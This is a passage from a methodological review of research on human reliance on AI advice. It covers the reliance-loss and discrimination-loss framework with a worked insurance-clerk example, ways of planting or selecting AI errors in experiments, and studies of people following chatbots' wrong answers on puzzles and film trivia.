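They object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it judges each decision by its result. If a model is 90 per cent likely to be right and the person is 60 per cent likely to be right alone, following the model is the right decision, even when the model turns out to be wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) likewise argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must allow for the limited information people have when they decide. The usual definition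 also treats every wrongly accepted output alike, whether the choice was nearly even or the person's own answer was far more likely to be right.

In the framework, a decision-maker receives two recommendations, one from a person and one from the model, and chooses between them. The person who makes the first recommendation may also be the decision-maker, as the clerk is. The ideal decision-maker sees the case and both recommendations and knows how often each is right in cases of that kind. An explanation of the model's answer cannot improve her choices, because it only repackages information already in the case and the answer, but it can bring real people's choices closer to hers.

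Suppose the clerk can see whether each claim is typed (cue A) or includes handwritten notes (cue B), which the model reads badly.

| Disagreements | Number | Model right | Clerk right | Ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue A, typed | 45 | 35 | 10 | Model |
| Cue B, handwritten | 25 | 5 | 20 | Clerk |

The clerk's original decisions, without the banner, then give the following results.

| Quantity | Meaning | Clerk |
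|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | Share of disagreements in which she chooses the model's answer | 36/70 = 51% |
| Appropriate reliance level | The same share for the ideal decision-maker | 45/70 = 64% |
| Rational baseline, $R_\varnothing$ | Accuracy from always using the better of the two recommenders | 150/200 = 0.75 |
| Rational benchmark, $R$ | Accuracy from the ideal choice in every case | 165/200 = 0.825 |
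| Mis-reliant benchmark, $R^m$ | Best accuracy possible at her own reliance level | 160/200 = 0.80 |
| Observed performance, $B$ | Her actual accuracy | 152/200 = 0.76 |

The benchmark of 165 consists of the 110 claims that both the model and the clerk got right, the 35 typed claims that only the model got right and the 20 handwritten claims that only the clerk got right. Guo and colleagues call the difference between benchmark and baseline, here 0.075, the value of rational complementation. It is the most anyone could gain by choosing between the recommenders case by case instead of always following the same one.

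For the mis-reliant benchmark, the ideal decision-maker must accept the model's answer in exactly 36 disagreements, as the clerk did. She chooses all 36 from the typed claims and can expect 28 of those answers to be right. She has to use the clerk's answer in the other nine typed claims, where it is right in two, and in the 25 handwritten claims, where it is right in 20. Adding the 110 shared right answers gives a total of 160 right answers.

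The shortfall between the benchmark and the clerk's actual accuracy now splits into two parts:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing} = \frac{0.825 - 0.80}{0.075} = 33\%$$

$$\text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing} = \frac{0.80 - 0.76}{0.075} = 53\%$$

She lost a third of the possible gain because she chose the model's answer too rarely, and more than half because she chose it on the wrong claims. She achieved the remaining 13 per cent. Telling her that the model misreads handwriting would address the larger loss, while telling her to trust it more could at best recover the reliance loss.

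Guo and colleagues measure both losses in payoffs, here accuracy, because the distance between two reliance levels does not show how much the difference affects the payoff. For example, if the person and the model were both guessing, every reliance level from 0 to 100 per cent would produce the same accuracy.

### How someone can accept most errors and still underrely

The clerk accepted 32 of the model's 50 wrong outputs, or 64 per cent, and on the everyday definition that is a lot of overreliance. By Guo and colleagues' definition she underrelies, because her reliance level is 51 per cent and the ideal is 64. (That 64 appears twice is a coincidence.)

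Twenty of the 32 errors the clerk accepted were mistakes she shared with the model from the start, and the reliance level leaves these out, as RAIR and RSR do. The ideal decision-maker also accepts wrong outputs, because she follows the model on all 45 typed disagreements, knowing that it will be wrong on about ten but not which ten. With the shared mistakes, she accepts 30 of the 50 wrong outputs, only two fewer than the clerk. They differ more on the right outputs, of which the ideal decision-maker rejects five and the clerk 16.

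According to Guo and colleagues, the same contradiction appears throughout published research. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the model alone, they seem to have used the model too little. Yet researchers who apply the usual definition to such results often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that the problem is overreliance. A researcher who reached that conclusion about the clerk might add the banner, which made her less accurate.

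### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Berger and colleagues, who use the same data, report that the model was 87 per cent accurate and people without help were 51 per cent accurate. Under every type of advice, always following the model would have produced better decisions than the participants made. It also beat the mis-reliant benchmark, which is the score an ideal decision-maker would get if she accepted the model's answers as seldom as the participants did.

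The rational benchmark was only slightly above the model's own accuracy. People whose accuracy is close to chance have little to add, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was badly suited to studying whether people and AI together can outperform either alone.

Guo and colleagues also compared participants who saw a heatmap of influential words with participants who saw a statement of the model's accuracy. Reliance loss was similar in both groups, but discrimination loss was lower with the accuracy statement. They suggest that the statement helped people recognise where the model was better than they were. This explanation is hard to follow, because a single overall accuracy figure is the same for every review and would more likely change how often people accepted the model's answers than which ones they accepted.

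The experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and a model about as accurate as the participants. People with the model's advice did better than either alone, but adding explanations produced no significant further improvement. Explanations had raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. (A change in criterion would produce this pattern.)

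The reanalysis partly supports them. Participants chose the model's answer more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their performance very little, because the mis-reliant benchmark was almost as high as the rational one. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss, and it was large, since participants achieved only a small part of the possible gain over the baseline. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend explanations that help people recognise which questions the model is likely to get wrong, rather than attempts to adjust their overall trust.

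Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. One group saw the model's prediction immediately, and another answered first and could then revise. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between them. Guo and colleagues found that the baseline was slightly higher for the group that saw the advice immediately, so that group did worse relative to what was possible. It also had a higher reliance loss but a slightly lower discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have helped people rely on the model about as often as they should, without helping them tell when to rely on it. This result is less certain than the LSAT one, because an appendix that repeats the calculation with another method appears to report the opposite difference in reliance loss.

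Participants in the same experiment gave both a yes/no prediction and a probability, and Guo and colleagues report that they did better with probabilities. The scoring rule explains at least part of this. Each prediction earned 1 minus its squared distance from the outcome, with arrest counted as 1 and no arrest as 0. Someone who always answers 50 per cent earns 0.75, while someone who gives yes/no answers must be right three times out of four to match that. Advice improved on people's unaided performance when they gave probabilities but not when they answered yes or no, which is better evidence that probabilities help.

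### What the benchmark takes for granted

To use the framework, researchers need to know what each person would have answered without the model. That is easy when people record a first answer, but neither Lai and Tan nor Bansal and colleagues asked for one from the people who received advice. In the re-arrest experiment, the group shown the prediction from the start didn't give one either. In such cases, researchers have to estimate the missing first answers using other people's answers.

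Berger and colleagues use control groups to estimate how often people accept a model's advice. If 40 per cent of unaided people disagree with the model on a case and only 30 per cent of people with advice do, they infer that a quarter of the potential disagreements ended in acceptance. When people with advice move away from the model's answer, they set the acceptance rate to zero. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody ignores the model completely or copies it without thinking, although both kinds of people presumably turn up in most experiments.

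It also needs a payoff. Experimenters can pay a fixed sum for each right answer, but outside the laboratory the person and the organisation may have different payoffs. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) includes the effort of working out an answer. In its model, a person who wants the best return for herself accepts the AI's answer when

$$P_{\text{AI}} \ge P_{\text{H}} - \frac{\text{cost of effort}}{\text{reward for a right answer} + \text{penalty for a wrong one}}$$

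where $P_{\text{AI}}$ and $P_{\text{H}}$ are the chances that the AI and the person are right. If the reward and the penalty are both £1 and the effort of judging a claim is worth 20 pence to the clerk, the last term is 0.1. She then does better to accept a model that is right 75 per cent of the time even when she would be right 84 per cent of the time herself. To the insurer this is overreliance. Better training would not change it, but a higher reward for accuracy might.

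The benchmark is difficult to estimate. The example has only two cues, but real claims differ in many ways and each may be unique. If the ideal decision-maker treats every claim as its own category, she knows from the data which recommender was right on each one and never chooses wrongly. The benchmark for the clerk's claims would then rise from 0.825 to 0.90. Reliance loss would shrink to 13 per cent and discrimination loss would grow to 80 per cent, even though the clerk's decisions were the same.

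Guo and colleagues recognize this problem and treat such a calculation as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and let the ideal decision-maker know only the group. Their main results use the upper bound, which in the clerk's case would exaggerate discrimination loss. But when they repeated the LSAT analysis with grouped cases, discrimination loss was still the main source of loss.

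The benchmark is too low in one respect. It allows only a choice between the two recommendations, so the 20 mistakes that the clerk and the model share count as unavoidable. A clerk who telephoned the claimant might catch some of them and score above 0.825. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that a choice between two answers does not suit numerical estimates, where people often settle on a value in between. It does not suit written summaries either, because a person can correct a summary in ways that neither she nor the model first proposed.

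Douer and Meyer tested whether people could come close to an ideal decision-maker under favourable conditions. Sixty students inspected rectangles on a screen and rejected those they thought came from a batch of defective items, which were usually longer. A red or green light showed an automated system's verdict. The students knew how many points they would lose for each kind of mistake, learned after every trial whether they had been right, and had 50 practice trials with each system. Sensitivity here means the ability to tell defective items from intact ones.

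| Student's own d' | System's d' | Best possible combined d' | Achieved d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The students reached between 85 and 91 per cent of the best possible sensitivity, close enough to make the ideal a fair standard for a task like this. Their worst misjudgement came when the system was much better than they were. An ideal student would have set the cutoff 3.9 lower under a red light than under a green one, on the scale that Douer and Meyer use. These students set it 2.0 lower on average, and ended up less sensitive than if they had simply copied the light. An insurance clerk has many more cues to learn than the length of a rectangle, and may not find out for months, if ever, whether a claim was genuine.

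## How errors are placed in a study

Errors in a study can be planted, selected or natural, and the choice determines what a researcher can conclude about the people who read them.

### Planted errors

A researcher can plant an error in the analyst's summary by changing one figure in an accurate version from 2.25 to 2.5. She shows the accurate version to a random half of the participants and the altered version to the rest. Because the texts differ only in that figure, any difference between the two groups' responses beyond chance is an effect of the error. A model's own mistakes rarely allow such a clean comparison, because the items it gets wrong are different from the items it gets right.

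Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) used a design close to this one in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. In their experiment, 450 people reported illegal posts on a simulated social network, two-thirds of them with help from an AI assistant. Each assisted participant saw two variants of the same legal case, one in which the assistant favoured the right provision of German criminal law and one in which it favoured a wrong one. When the assistant only recommended a provision, people chose correctly in 86.7 per cent of cases if the recommendation was right and 46.0 per cent if it was wrong.

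The researcher still has to confirm that the original was right and the altered version is wrong. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, had ChatGPT write one genuine and two false answers to each of 64 general questions. They checked the genuine answers by hand, and kept a question only if two language models agreed that neither false answer implied the genuine one. This test is weak because a true answer that leaves out a detail would also pass. Checking by hand can reveal many alterations that didn't make the response wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model corrupt correct responses. In the sample they checked, 92.2 per cent of altered answers to technical questions were wrong, but only 59.4 per cent of altered creative writing was.

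Planted errors may also be unlike real ones. In an example from Nahar and colleagues, the milder false answer changes "white" to "pale violet hue" and adds the word "surprisingly". The more extreme one mentions a "closely guarded secret of space agencies worldwide". A reader could reject either answer for its tone without knowing the facts, so people may catch errors like these more often than real ones.

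The choice of errors can also make a study underestimate how often people fix them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes produced a "silent" defect, one that passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39 per cent. They would presumably have fixed a larger share of a coding agent's everyday mistakes, because some of those make a test fail.

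Sometimes a participant's own behaviour determines whether they see an error. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students built chatbots, and a hidden mechanism made the replies false whenever a student's instructions got a low rating for clarity, specificity or coherence. This suited a lesson about unreliable AI, but it meant that students who wrote weaker instructions saw more errors. Comparing students who saw many errors with those who saw few would therefore mix the effect of the errors with differences in skill.

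### Selected errors

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, looked for questions that a model would get wrong on its own. They chose six about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, because online text was unlikely to mention them. Step 3.5 Flash, the language model in their experiments, almost always answered them wrongly, so the errors were real and in the model's own words. After the first of their five experiments, they replayed saved answers so that everyone who received advice got a complete one.

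This method greatly overstates how often models fail. It can show what people do with a wrong answer, but not how often a wrong answer would mislead them in normal use. People may also treat advice differently when it is usually right, which Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge they did not test.

Selected errors are also specific to a particular model. When the researchers tried three newer models, all of them failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. People's reactions to a wrong answer may change more slowly than the errors do, but repeating the study with a current model would require new questions.

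The right answer must come from a source other than the model, in this case the films. Two of the researchers marked the free-text answers by hand. The team had planned to use two language models to check which responses amounted to "I don't know", but both were unreliable.

### Natural errors

When a study uses natural errors, the mix of right and wrong outputs can match what people see in practice. Researchers can then measure the overall benefit of an aid. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), for example, an assistant raised reviewers' accuracy on court cases by 5.3 percentage points over the unassisted baseline.

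It is harder to know which outputs were wrong, because somebody has to identify the errors afterwards and a list of known errors leaves out those that nobody noticed. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) records who introduced and who caught each error in three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The person caught 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the specialised agents' errors. These are not detection rates in the usual sense, because they leave out errors that nobody caught and include errors that an agent may have caught before the person had a chance to see them. Between 59 and 68 per cent of corrections involved two or more participants in introducing, finding or fixing the error, which makes it difficult to credit one of them.

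Even with a reliable answer key, it may be unclear whether an output was right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an experiment with an AI fact-checking assistant, classifies outputs by the assistant's final verdict. The paper acknowledges that a right verdict can come with wrong intermediate steps. A person who follows one of those steps to a wrong conclusion would appear to have rejected good advice.

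The most serious problem is that models tend to make natural errors on items that people also find hard, so a person may miss an error because the item is hard rather than because they deferred to the model.

### Why an unassisted baseline matters

Suppose the insurer sorts a set of claims by whether the model's advice was correct, and has two groups of clerks assess the claims, one with the advice and one without.

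| Clerks' accuracy | Claims the model got right | Claims the model got wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With advice | 85% | 45% | 40 points |
| Without advice | 75% | 55% | 20 points |
| Effect of advice | +10 points | −10 points | 20 points |

Half of the 40-point gap in the top row exists even without advice, because the claims that the model got wrong are harder. The other 20 points come equally from right advice that helped and wrong advice that harmed. If the insurer looked only at the top row, it might wrongly blame deference for the whole gap.

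Similarly, in the fact-checking experiment, the statements that the assistant misjudged were apparently harder for people too. The baseline group was right on 71.3 per cent of the statements that the assistant judged correctly. On those it misjudged, people who saw the evidence it had gathered, but not its verdict, were right on 64.0 per cent, with no sign that the evidence had affected their performance.

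A baseline is just as necessary with selected errors. In the film experiments without payment for accuracy, people answered 9.2 per cent of questions correctly with access to the model and only 27.5 per cent without it, so most of the failures would have occurred anyway.

The share of right answers understates the harm done by the model's advice, because unassisted people often declined to answer. In Study 3, the fourth of the five experiments, they were right on 28 per cent of questions, declined 32 per cent and were wrong on 40 per cent. With the advice, people were right on 11 per cent, declined 2 per cent and were wrong on 87 per cent, so wrong answers rose by 47 points while right answers fell by 17.

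Studies that plant errors also need a baseline. The 41-point gap between right and wrong recommendations in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. The study included an unassisted group, but its main accuracy tests compared only the two assisted groups.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, set out to measure automation bias in doctors who use ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of this kind, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients. One group could consult error-free advice from ChatGPT, and the other could consult advice with planted errors. The second group scored lower. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so this comparison cannot show whether the errors made doctors worse than they would have been alone. About 30 per cent of doctors chose not to consult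 it, but they were not randomly assigned to work without it, so they cannot serve as a baseline group.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) counts an item as overreliance only if most unassisted people answered it correctly and the AI's suggestions led assisted people to answer incorrectly. This separates deference to the AI from the difficulty of the item, but it excludes harm on harder items. For example, an item would not count if the AI's advice cut accuracy from 45 per cent to 10 per cent.

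### Kind, plausibility and severity

The kind of error affects what a reader must do to find it. If the analyst's summary swaps the names of two programs, she can check the names against the report. If it reverses a relation, calling the slower program the faster one, she may notice a conflict with the rest of the text. If it omits that the test ran on only one machine, nothing on the page looks wrong, and she has to know what is missing.

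To compare kinds of error fairly, a researcher needs to place each kind in the same items. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) planted three kinds of error in AI-written plans: an incorrect step, a missing step and superfluous steps. Each kind appeared in only one task, and the tasks came in a fixed order, so the paper makes no claims about which kind is easiest to detect. Sekwenz and colleagues varied the kind of error at random. The odds of choosing the right provision were about ten times as high after an irrelevant suggestion as after a near miss, a wrong provision close in meaning to the right one.

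An error's plausibility is separate from its severity, since changing 2.25 to 2.5 is plausible whether or not a large purchase depends on the figure. Nahar and colleagues' major errors were both further from the truth and more noticeable, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two properties. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) examined both. People gave an AI lower ratings when it missed someone who was easy to see, and also when it missed someone in danger. The study measured ratings of the system rather than how often people detected its errors, but the results suggest that researchers should vary visibility and consequences independently.

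### Frequency and position

Participants in many experiments see far more errors than ordinary users do. Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues were false, and three of the five plans in the forcing-function study contained an error. People who notice several errors may become more willing to reject everything, as the clerk did when she saw the banner. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied the error rate, setting it at 10, 30 or 50 per cent.

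Feedback lets people learn the error rate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the right answer after every question. This design is useful for studying how trust develops, but users often get no such feedback.

The position of an error can matter too. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This fits the idea that a failure makes people alert only briefly. But the result comes from 18 people, and defects before and after a visible failure had almost the same overall correction rate (39 and 40 per cent). Randomising the order prevents position from distorting other comparisons, but a study needs many more people to measure the effect of position itself.

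### Warnings, rewards and debriefing

Participants may look harder for errors if they know that errors are there. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, which is a realistic warning for a programmer. Asking about accuracy can also change how people engage with content, so Nahar and colleagues let people like, dislike or share each answer before rating its accuracy.

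Paying people for accuracy affects how they treat advice. In three of the film experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. This raised accuracy by five to seven percentage points among people with access to the wrong advice. Among people without access to it, accuracy rose by six points in one experiment and did not improve in the other two. Participants paid for accuracy also consulted the model less often when doing so was optional. Studies without such payments may therefore overestimate overreliance in jobs where mistakes have serious consequences.

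Studies should also reward people for accepting correct outputs. If people earn money for finding faults and lose nothing for false alarms, their best strategy is to reject too many outputs. The effort of correcting an error has the opposite effect, making people more likely to accept faulty outputs. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people extracted emissions data from company reports and were less likely to correct the AI when doing so took extra work.

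Researchers who conceal planted errors should explain them afterwards, as Sekwenz and colleagues did, because participants may otherwise leave with a false belief about law or medicine. The explanation must come after the last measurement, which is also a good time to ask whether participants guessed that the errors were deliberate.

### How many errors are enough

Showing each participant more errors gives less extra information than it seems to, because one person's responses resemble each other. If $n$ people each see $m$ errors and the correlation between one person's responses is $\rho$, the effective number of independent trials is

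$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n\,m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For a detection rate $p$, the 95 per cent margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}}$. Suppose each participant judges 20 items, the correlation is 0.3 and people detect 40 per cent of errors.

| Participants | Error rate | Error trials | Effective trials | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10% | 600 | about 460 | ±4.5 points |
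| 300 | 50% | 3,000 | about 810 | ±3.4 points |
| 600 | 10% | 1,200 | about 920 | ±3.2 points |

Showing each of 300 participants five times as many errors narrows the margin of error by only about one point and makes the model unrealistically bad. Doubling the number of participants narrows the margin slightly more and keeps the error rate at 10 per cent. With 300 participants, the effective number of trials could not exceed 1,000, no matter how many errors each person saw.

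Comparisons between groups need more data. If the researcher splits the 300 people into two equal groups at the 10 per cent error rate, the margin of error on the difference in detection rates is about ±9 percentage points. The registration for *Trust or Verify?* specified 25 doctors per group and gave 8 percentage points as the smallest detectable difference in diagnostic scores, so the study could easily have missed a smaller effect.

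These margins also leave out differences between items, which can be large. In the programming study, the share of silent defects that people fixed ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. Suppose detection rates vary between items with a standard deviation of 20 points. If all 300 people see the same two errors, the choice of items adds a margin of about ±28 points to any conclusion about errors in general. If the researcher rotates the errors so that each of the 20 items is wrong for 30 people, that margin falls to about ±9 points, and each person still sees only two errors.

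### Specification of a sound study

For the analyst's task, a researcher could prepare a correct and an incorrect version of 20 summaries, identical except for the error, and have experts check both. Each participant would read two incorrect versions and 18 correct ones, and the researcher would rotate the errors across summaries and positions. A separate, randomly assigned group would answer the same questions using the source reports without the model's output.

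The researcher would record when participants reject correct summaries as well as when they reject wrong ones, and would keep participants who raise many false alarms in the sample. Sekwenz and colleagues excluded some people for reporting harmless posts, which risks making the remaining participants look more discerning than they were.

The analysis should treat both people and items as random effects, that is, as samples from larger populations. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ rejects summary $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 for a wrong version and 0 for a right one, a suitable model is

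$$z(P_{ij}) = \alpha + \beta w_{ij} + a_i + b_i w_{ij} + s_j + t_j w_{ij}$$

Here $\beta$ is d' for an average person and an average summary. $a_i$ and $b_i$ let people differ in suspicion and in discrimination, while $s_j$ and $t_j$ let summaries differ in how suspicious they look and how easy their errors are to spot. The unassisted group has no output to reject, so the researcher would compare its final accuracy with the assisted group's, separately for right and wrong versions, again allowing for differences between people and items.

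## Experiments in which the public receives wrong answers

Most people who use chatbots have no training in checking their answers. Two sets of experiments from 2026 tested what such people do when a chatbot gives them wrong answers. One used puzzles that anyone can check with a little arithmetic, and the other used film trivia that few people can check.

### Puzzles with an optional chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

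In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) shown beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. The planted errors were of a kind that people often make without help.

A third experiment had 450 participants, recruited online. Half of them could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they were right. Everyone answered one question without the chatbot as a baseline.

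| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy alone | Accuracy, right advice available | Accuracy, wrong advice available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The two columns on following advice cover only the questions on which people opened the chatbot, slightly more than half of all questions in the first experiment. On those questions, people rejected 20.2 per cent of wrong answers and 7.3 per cent of right ones. These rates give a d' of about 0.6 and a c of about 1.1, so people could somewhat distinguish right advice from wrong but were strongly biased towards accepting advice.

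People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time. This overstates how often it misled them, because it includes people who would have said 10 cents anyway. Having wrong advice available lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points compared with working alone. People opened the chatbot on only 52.8 per cent of these questions, so if its presence made no difference on the others, accuracy fell by about 27 points where they did open it (14.3 ÷ 0.528). Out of every 100 consultations that produced wrong advice, then, people followed it in about 80, but in roughly 53 of those they would have been wrong without it.

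The other 27 are still a serious loss. Without the chatbot, people would have answered correctly in about 47 of those 100 cases, but with it they did so in at most 20. The advice therefore eliminated more than half of the right answers they would otherwise have given.

People with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 65.3 for those without it. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every question. They were about equally confident whether the available advice was right or wrong, although they answered 74.4 per cent of questions correctly when it was right and 37.7 per cent when it was wrong.

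In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question, which lowered unaided accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. People under time pressure followed 67.4 per cent of right advice and 72.3 per cent of wrong advice, while those without a limit followed 80.3 and 74.6 per cent. Time pressure may have removed people's slight tendency to follow right advice more often than wrong advice, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

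### What payment and feedback changed

Payment and feedback together more than doubled the share of wrong advice that people rejected, from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent, while the share of right advice they rejected fell slightly. By the formulas of signal detection theory, d' rose from about 0.3 to 1.2 and c fell from 1.0 to 0.8. People had therefore become better at telling right advice from wrong, and their general suspicion had changed little. Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduces uncritical acceptance.

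But payment and feedback also made people much better at solving the puzzles without the chatbot. Their accuracy rose by about 22 points, almost exactly as much as the rate at which they rejected wrong advice. Compared with working without the chatbot, receiving wrong advice lowered accuracy by 18.7 points with payment and feedback and by 11.7 points without them. Each person answered only one question alone, so these estimates are imprecise and the difference between them could be due to chance. Still, the results give no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice. People may have rejected it more often simply because they knew the right answer more often.

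The experiment also can't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible.

In the first experiment, an increase of one standard deviation in trust in AI multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by about 3.5, while the same increase in fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) cut them to about a quarter. People who enjoy effortful thinking used the chatbot less, but once they opened it, they followed its wrong answers about as often as other participants. When Shaw and Nave pooled all their data, however, these people did reject more wrong advice. The trust result is harder to interpret because participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, and following the chatbot may have led them to report more trust.

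### Film questions with the option to decline

A person who doesn't know an answer can also say so, and Marcoccia and colleagues made that their main outcome. Each of their 3,132 participants answered the six film questions that the language model almost always got wrong. The researchers counted blank answers, "I don't know" and random typing as declining to answer. (Random typing may say more about boredom than about ignorance.)

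In the first of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6 per cent. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The other three experiments added the 10-cent rewards and penalties for about half of the participants, who neither gained nor lost money by declining.

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
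|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, advice on request | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, with payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, advice on request | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, with payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, advice always displayed | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, with payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Study 2 also asked people how confident they were after each question. Without payment, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it, although those with AI were right only about a third as often. Declined questions can't explain much of this gap, because even if everyone who declined had reported zero confidence, people without AI would have averaged only about 36 on the questions they answered. Asking about confidence may have encouraged guessing, since people without AI declined far less often in Study 2 than in the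 other experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected this and dropped the confidence question from the later studies.

The researchers had predicted that payment would make people decline more often and that AI would weaken this effect, but AI did not weaken it in any of the three experiments. The effect of payment was small with or without AI, and in people without AI it was clear only in Study 3. Payment reduced requests for advice from an average of 5.44 of the six questions to 4.93 in Study 2, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3.

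Under these payment rules, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 3, people without AI were right on 27 per cent of questions and wrong on 32 per cent, so they lost half a cent per question on average. People with AI were right on 16 per cent and wrong on 76 per cent, so they lost 6 cents per question on average and would have done better to decline every question.

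Study 4 showed AI advice beside every question, imitating the search engines and writing assistants that increasingly offer AI answers nobody requested. People declined about as rarely as in Study 3 and were right slightly less often. The two studies ran separately, so people were not randomly assigned to either having to ask for advice or seeing it automatically. But the people without AI did about equally well in both studies, which makes the comparison more credible.

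Most of the difference in accuracy may be due to how many people saw the advice. Without payment, people in Study 3 asked for advice on 88 per cent of questions, and access to it lowered accuracy by 17 points. If only the advice they asked for did harm, it lowered accuracy by about 19 points on the questions where they saw it, which is close to the 20 points for displayed advice in Study 4. People therefore seem to have been no more wary of advice they had not asked for.

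### Surrender or reasonable deference

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as with a calculator. Another interpretation is that people defer to chatbots as they do to an encyclopedia, because it is usually right and they have no particular reason to doubt it this time. The two interpretations overlap, since Shaw and Nave accept that surrender "is not inherently irrational" and can be the best policy when the system is better than the person.

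Surrendering and offloading differ in how the person is thinking, which the experiments mostly do not record. When the chatbot was wrong, Shaw and Nave classified anyone who followed it as surrendering and anyone who overrode it and got the right answer as offloading. By this rule, 73.2 per cent of such cases across their experiments were surrender and 19.7 per cent were offloading. In the other 7.1 per cent, people rejected the advice but gave a wrong answer of their own. A person who worked through the bat-and-ball problem, arrived at the wrong answer of 10 cents and then found that the chatbot agreed would still count as surrendering.

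Deferring to the chatbot also improved average accuracy in these experiments, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. In the first experiment, if right and wrong advice had been equally common, people with access to the chatbot would have averaged about 51 per cent accuracy, compared with 46 per cent for those without. If people had behaved the same way, access would have helped as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36 per cent of the time, and a chatbot that was right 90 per cent of the time would have raised accuracy to about 67 per cent.

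Deferring to the model looks less sensible in the film experiments, because its advice was nearly always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool therefore cannot explain the results. This does not follow, because whether it is sensible to rely on a source depends on what one knows about it. Participants did not know which model they were using or that the researchers had chosen questions it would fail. Newer models were often right on most of the same questions, so a regular user of such a model could reasonably have expected a right answer. Accuracy fell below the unaided level, so some people gave up answers they knew or could have reached, but a person with a hazy memory of a film might reasonably do that.

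The payment results fit this interpretation less well. If people consulted the model because they thought it was the best source available, they should have consulted it at least as often when they could earn or lose money, but they consulted it less. Part of the original reliance was therefore probably a way to save effort, though people still asked for advice on most questions when money was at stake. Saving effort can also be reasonable when a right answer earns nothing.

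### Comparisons that could separate the two

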